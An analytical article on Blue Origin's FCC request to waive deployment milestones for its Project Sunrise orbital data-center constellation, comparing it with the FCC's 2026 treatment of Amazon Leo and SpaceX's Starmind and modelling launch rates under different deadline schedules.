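Launch rates for Vulcan and Ariane 6 have grown much more slowly than their makers expected. In 2022, ULA's chief executive said the company would need to build 20 to 25 Vulcans a year, and Arianespace, the European company that sells Ariane 6, planned 11 or 12 launches, according to The Space Review. In 2025, Vulcan flew once and Ariane 6 flew four times. Amazon had already ordered 38 Vulcan launches and 18 Ariane 6 launches, so neither company has much capacity to spare.

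The remaining options are worse. Export controls prevent American companies from launching satellites on Chinese rockets, and sanctions rule out Russian ones. Rocket Lab's Neutron, designed to carry 13 tonnes to low orbit, might take five two-tonne satellites at a time.

If Vulcan and Ariane 6 reached the highest launch rates in their 2022 plans and carried only Project Sunrise satellites, they would make 37 launches a year between them. Scaling down Amazon's payloads for a near-polar orbit gives about nine two-tonne satellites per Vulcan and seven per Ariane 6, or roughly 310 satellites a year.

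## The waiver Blue Origin wants and how the FCC has treated others

Blue Origin has asked the FCC to let it deploy Project Sunrise with no deadline. It wants a waiver of both the milestones and the surety bond, and the main text of its application proposes no other schedule.

Two decisions from 2026 suggest that the FCC will give Blue Origin plenty of time but will still set deadlines. In June the FCC let Amazon keep launching its internet constellation past a milestone the company was about to miss. In November it gave SpaceX 14 years to deploy Starmind.

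### Blue Origin's argument

The FCC can waive a rule for good cause. Blue Origin describes a two-part test, in which special circumstances must justify an exception and the exception must serve the public better than the rule would. The FCC also generally asks whether a waiver would defeat the rule's purpose, and the company builds its case on that question:

1. The FCC created milestones and bonds to stop companies from warehousing unused spectrum.
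2. The FCC has already said that its bond is no longer necessary for this, and that a bond does little good when a system neither blocks others nor seeks priority.
3. Project Sunrise would use little spectrum, with no right to cause interference or to be protected from it, so "there can be no spectrum warehousing concerns."
4. Blue Origin wants no priority over other users, since it has also asked to skip the processing round that would provide it.

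If all of this is right, the deadlines and the bond would serve no purpose for Project Sunrise.

But the FCC's *Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), the June decision on Amazon, lists rapid deployment and timely service to the public among the goals of milestones, along with preventing warehousing. A license without deadlines would advance neither of those first two goals. Blue Origin says elsewhere in its application that a quick grant would let it start using solar power in orbit sooner, which is a reason to decide quickly but not to remove the deadlines.

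The FCC statements that Blue Origin cites are also about the bond. In the same proposal, the FCC planned to loosen the milestones rather than abolish them, and Blue Origin supported the looser dates. In its final rules of July 2026, the FCC dropped the bond for systems outside a processing round but kept four milestones for them. It therefore accepted Blue Origin's reasoning about the bond but only part of its reasoning about the deadlines.

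The FCC abolished milestones for one group of spacecraft, including those that tow or service others, because their missions are usually narrow and short, unlike the mission of a 51,600-satellite constellation.

Blue Origin also offers little legal support for the waiver. It cites seven earlier FCC decisions to justify skipping the processing round, but none in which the agency waived milestones. It describes the penalty for missing a milestone as a bond of $1 million to $5 million and doesn't mention the much more serious cap on the license.

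### Can a system without protection hoard anything?

Blue Origin is mostly right about spectrum. An unused license does harm when other companies have to design their systems around it. Without protection, Blue Origin could not object if a newcomer's signals drowned out its own, and it would have to change frequency or stop transmitting if its signals interfered with anyone else's. The new rules formally require part of this by barring systems outside a processing round from materially constraining future users of the same band.

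Blue Origin has asked for two 500-megahertz blocks of spectrum and says its transmitters would pick narrow channels within them as needed. SpaceX made nearly the same argument for its own data centers, saying it "could not preclude other operators that want to use the band."

Even so, Blue Origin may use radio more than it suggests. In one passage of its application, it says it plans no radio transmissions in normal operation, but in another it lists "routine nominal operations" among the uses. Satellites would also need radio while climbing to their orbits and coming down. If Blue Origin replaced 10,320 satellites a year, and each spent three months on the way up and three on the way down, more than 5,000 would be in one of those phases at any time. Some satellites would also malfunction, and an operator can't easily stop transmitting for the benefit of other spectrum users while steering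 a failing satellite out of the way.

The argument's bigger gap is that it leaves out orbits, which the FCC's definition of warehousing also covers. Blue Origin could fairly reply that the definition refers to "preemptive rights," and that a license doesn't reserve an altitude the way it can protect a frequency. But later applicants still have to consider planned satellites as well as working ones when they assess collision risks, so a constellation with one satellite in orbit and permission for 51,599 more could complicate their plans for years.

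The FCC has approved six Starmind shells between 500 and 1,002 km, within the 500 to 1,800 km range that Project Sunrise would occupy. If Blue Origin spread its satellites evenly by altitude, almost 20,000 would fly between 500 and 1,002 km, although Starmind's shells don't fill all of that range.

### An unfinished design with no due date

The request is harder to defend because Blue Origin also asks the FCC, in the application's "Substantial Completion" section, to accept an unfinished satellite design and debris plan for now. This second request is reasonable by itself, because a company may not want to pay for a finished design before it knows whether it can get a license. But if the FCC granted both waivers, it would have no finished design and no date by which to expect one.

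The FCC normally uses milestones to find out whether a company is committed to its project. It decided to start the deployment clock even for licenses granted before the debris plan is ready, explaining that this would discourage companies from using such licenses to get more time. The agency has therefore already considered flexibility on both design and dates, and chose to allow it only on design.

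NASA's concern about launch windows for government missions depends on how many satellites are in orbit and how quickly they arrive. A long schedule would postpone the crowding, but if Blue Origin left most launches until the end, NASA could still have to adapt to tens of thousands of new satellites within a few years.

### Amazon's argument comes back to Blue Origin

Amazon asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's data-center constellation, partly because it would need far more launches than the world could provide. SpaceX defended its plan in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), three days before Blue Origin filed its application. SpaceX then asked the FCC to apply Amazon's criticism to Project Sunrise as well.

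Blue Origin and Amazon are separate companies, so Amazon's statements to the FCC don't bind Blue Origin. But the launch arithmetic is the same whichever company does it. If their satellites last five years, both constellations would need more replacement satellites each year than were launched worldwide in 2025.

Amazon's objection to Starmind is weaker against Project Sunrise, which is about a nineteenth the size. But SpaceX launches more mass to orbit than everyone else combined. Starmind would require about 77 times as many satellites as SpaceX has launched for Starlink, while Project Sunrise would require 17,200 times as many spacecraft as New Glenn has released. That comparison is harsh on a new rocket, but it shows why SpaceX would want the FCC to ask both companies the same question.

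In November, the FCC denied Amazon's petition against Starmind and said that the commercial viability of orbital data centers was not for the agency to judge, according to Canales. Canales previously worked at Viasat, whose petition the FCC also denied. SpaceX had demanded equal treatment to put pressure on Blue Origin, but such treatment would now help Blue Origin.

Like Viasat, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) objected to the looser milestones, warning that they would "invite speculative applications and spectrum warehousing." The FCC adopted them anyway for systems without priority. For data-center constellations, the milestones are therefore the main test of whether a company can launch the satellites it has requested.

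### How Amazon missed its deadline

The FCC licensed the first generation of Amazon's Leo constellation in July 2020 and required Amazon to have 1,616 satellites working by July 30, 2026 and all 3,232 by July 30, 2029. In January 2026, Amazon told the FCC that it would miss the first deadline. It had launched 180 satellites and expected to have about 700 by the deadline. It asked for two more years or, failing that, a waiver.

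Even the forecast of 700 was much too high. Amazon had 331 satellites in June, according to TechSpot's *Amazon just got a reprieve* (2026), and a little over 400 in December. It had expected to launch 520 in six months but launched about 220 in ten months.

Amazon mainly blamed its launch providers. It said rockets were late and in short supply, and that bad weather, technical faults and priority for government missions caused further delays. Its prototypes also flew late, which held up the final design and mass production.

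It had tried to catch up by switching providers, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on launch facilities, and paying extra for earlier launches. New Glenn was among the rockets it was waiting for. The explosion on May 28, eight days before the FCC's decision, ruled out launching 48 more satellites on New Glenn in June.

### What the FCC gave Amazon

The FCC granted Amazon a partial waiver on June 5. The agency did not cap the constellation on July 30, so Amazon kept permission for all 3,232 satellites. It also waived a requirement that an operator meet the first milestone before the second, but kept the final deadline of July 2029.

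Amazon still faced penalties for missing the first deadline. It had not asked to keep its surety bond, and the FCC ordered it to forfeit the bond if it missed the July milestone. Satellites launched after that date also temporarily lost their priority over systems from later processing rounds. They regain it on March 30, 2028 or when Amazon reaches 1,616 satellites, whichever comes first. Amazon can move the 2028 date up to October 30, 2027 by certifying that it has built enough satellites for the first milestone and bought enough launches for them.

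That certification seems achievable. Amazon had built more than 1,000 satellites by October and says it can make 30 a week. At that rate, another 600 would take about five months. So the FCC rewards Amazon for having satellites and launch contracts ready, even if the rockets are late.

SpaceX did not object to letting Amazon continue, but wanted the FCC to move the unlaunched satellites to a later processing round. It argued that other operators had planned on the FCC enforcing the cap, and that more Amazon satellites would cause more interference than they had expected. The FCC replied that Amazon had clearly intended to deploy, so its rivals should have planned for the full constellation. It considered the temporary loss of priority enough to address SpaceX's objections.

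The decision is encouraging for any company short of rockets, because the FCC said that Amazon's launch delays "do not implicate the spectrum warehousing concerns" behind the milestones. But one ground for an extension is that the delay was beyond the company's control, and Blue Origin would have a harder time arguing that about a shortage of New Glenn launches because it makes the rocket itself.

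Amazon also had much more to show. The table compares the two companies on factors that the FCC said it may consider.

| Factor | Amazon Leo in January 2026 | Project Sunrise when Blue Origin applied |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite design | In mass production | Unfinished |
| Satellites launched | 180 | None |
| Investment | More than $10 billion | No figure in the application's main text |
| Launch plan | Detailed schedule | None |
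| Final deadline | Promised to meet July 2029 | Asked for no deadline |

Comparing a company five years into its license with one that has just applied is a little unfair. But the comparison suggests that the FCC would be more receptive if Blue Origin asked for relief after building and launching some satellites.

The FCC also wanted a competitor to Starlink, the only network then selling broadband to Americans from low Earth orbit. Blue Origin could likewise argue that its constellation would add competition, now that SpaceX has the only licensed data-center constellation.

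If Blue Origin missed a milestone, most of the penalties Amazon faced would have little effect on it. The bond is small and no longer applies outside processing rounds, and Project Sunrise would have no priority to lose. Only the cap would matter, and the FCC waived that penalty for Amazon.

Amazon may need more help before 2029. It has less than 32 months to launch about 2,830 more satellites, or 89 a month, four times its average since January. In November, after the Vulcan failure, Canales concluded that Amazon could not finish on time with its other booked launches. Its new order for 120 New Glenn launches will add little, because those flights begin in 2029.

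### What the FCC gave Starmind

SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026, to operate its data-center constellation at altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km, according to an FCC notice (2026). Like Blue Origin, it applied before the FCC adopted its new milestones. The FCC approved up to one million satellites on November 25.

Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, takes these deadlines from the order:

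- One satellite by November 25, 2033
- 10% of the constellation by November 25, 2035
- 50% by November 25, 2038
- The rest by November 25, 2040

*FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) gives the same first and last dates. The four dates fall 7, 9, 12 and 14 years after the license, as in the new rules for systems outside a processing round. SpaceX does not have to post a bond.

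The FCC evidently did not require proof that SpaceX could launch at that pace. If SpaceX barely met each deadline, it would have to launch 500,000 satellites in the last two years. At 40 per Starship, the earlier estimate for two-tonne satellites, that would take 6,250 launches a year. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared. At that rate, launching the first 10% of Starmind would take 17 years.

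EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) reports that the FCC granted only part of SpaceX's application and deferred the rest. It accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km, according to Canales, and put off a decision on whether SpaceX could leave dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun.

A similar condition could restrict Project Sunrise more than any milestone. Only about 8% of the constellation's altitude range lies below 600 km. If Blue Origin spread its satellites evenly across that range, it could launch about 4,000 before it needed approval to go higher. That is fewer than the 5,160 it would need by year nine, so it would have to put more satellites in its lower orbital planes or get a fuller debris plan approved in time.

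### Starmind's schedule applied to Project Sunrise

Project Sunrise is a close match for Starmind in legal terms. Both applications were pending when the rules changed, and both companies offered to use spectrum without protection. The simplest prediction is therefore that Blue Origin will get the same schedule. With 48 satellites per launch, it would look like this:

| Deadline | Satellites working | Total launches | Launches a year since the previous deadline |
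|---|---|---|---|
| Year 7 | 1 | 1 | Less than 1 |
| Year 9 | 5,160 | 108 | 54 |
| Year 12 | 25,800 | 538 | 143 |
| Year 14 | 51,600 | 1,075 | 269 |

A company that launched only the minimum required would make 967 of its 1,075 launches, or 90%, in the last five years. It would average 193 launches a year over that period, and its annual rate in the final two years would be 1.6 times Falcon 9's record of 165. If each launch carried 15 two-tonne satellites, the rate in those two years would be 860 a year.

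The actual rush would be worse because satellites wear out. If each one lasted five years, everything launched before year nine would have retired by year 14, so Blue Origin would have to launch all 51,600 satellites in the last five years. If it had launched only the minimum up to year 12, it would need about 323 launches a year in the final two years. Blue Origin could spread the work more evenly by reaching 215 launches a year by year nine and staying there. It would then meet the last two milestones, and it would need the same rate afterward to replace old satellites.

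Falcon 9's history gives an idea of how much of the constellation Blue Origin might deploy. Suppose the FCC grants the license at the start of 2027, and New Glenn's launch rate from that year on matches Falcon 9's from 2017 on. That growth in launch rate was the most favorable of the three cases considered earlier.

New Glenn would fly 554 times by the end of 2035. After 174 launches for outside customers and 136 for TeraWave, 244 would remain, more than the 108 that Project Sunrise needs by year nine. In either of the slower growth cases, New Glenn would not have finished its launches for outside customers by then.

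If Blue Origin then held the rate at 165 launches a year, it could also meet the year-12 milestone, which would take about 143 launches a year. The other 22 or so could serve other uses, such as replacing TeraWave satellites. But Blue Origin would miss the last milestone, because New Glenn would fly 825 times over the final five years, enough for only 39,600 satellites even if Project Sunrise used every launch.

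### What each outcome would change for launch planning

The table compares a full waiver with the two schedules, again assuming 48 satellites per launch. The last column also assumes that Blue Origin launches only 24 times a year for Project Sunrise and that each satellite lasts five years. That would sustain a fleet of 5,760 satellites.

| Outcome | First large deadline | Deadline for all 1,075 launches | Result at 24 launches a year |
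|---|---|---|---|
| Full waiver | None | None | Fleet of 5,760, with permission to add more |
| Starmind-style schedule | 108 launches by year 9 | Year 14 | Capped at 5,760 in year 12 |
| Ordinary six- and nine-year rule | 538 launches by year 6 | Year 9 | Capped at 5,760 in year 6 |

The same rockets would support the same number of satellites in all three cases, but Blue Origin could keep its permission to expand for a different length of time in each.

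With a full waiver, Blue Origin could wait for the larger 9×4, a California pad or a cheaper upper stage before launching in large numbers. It could also stop at whatever fleet size made money, rather than launch satellites it had no customers for to meet a deadline. Its time would still be limited, because the FCC's new rules set a default license term of 20 years. The agency has granted most renewals but has not decided how it will treat future ones.

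A Starmind-style schedule would allow almost the same approach at first. One satellite operating for 90 days would keep all 51,600 authorized until year nine. If the FCC granted the license in 2027, Blue Origin could focus on TeraWave and its outside customers until 2034, launching only demonstrations for Project Sunrise.

After that, Blue Origin would need about 54 launches a year, slightly more than the 50 it has asked to make from LC-36A. It would therefore have to start work on more pads, particularly the one in California, well before 2034. After those 108 launches, it could decide whether to pay for the next 430 or accept a smaller constellation.

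The ordinary rule would force Blue Origin to change its plans much sooner. Even if New Glenn followed the most favorable growth curve and carried only Sunrise satellites, it would fly 166 times by the end of 2032, enough for fewer than 8,000 satellites. The company would do better to ask for a smaller constellation, since the milestones are percentages of the number on the license. For 8,000 satellites, it would need 84 launches by year six instead of 538. It could also delay the license until the satellite design and the pads were ready, because the deadlines are counted from the date the FCC grants the license.
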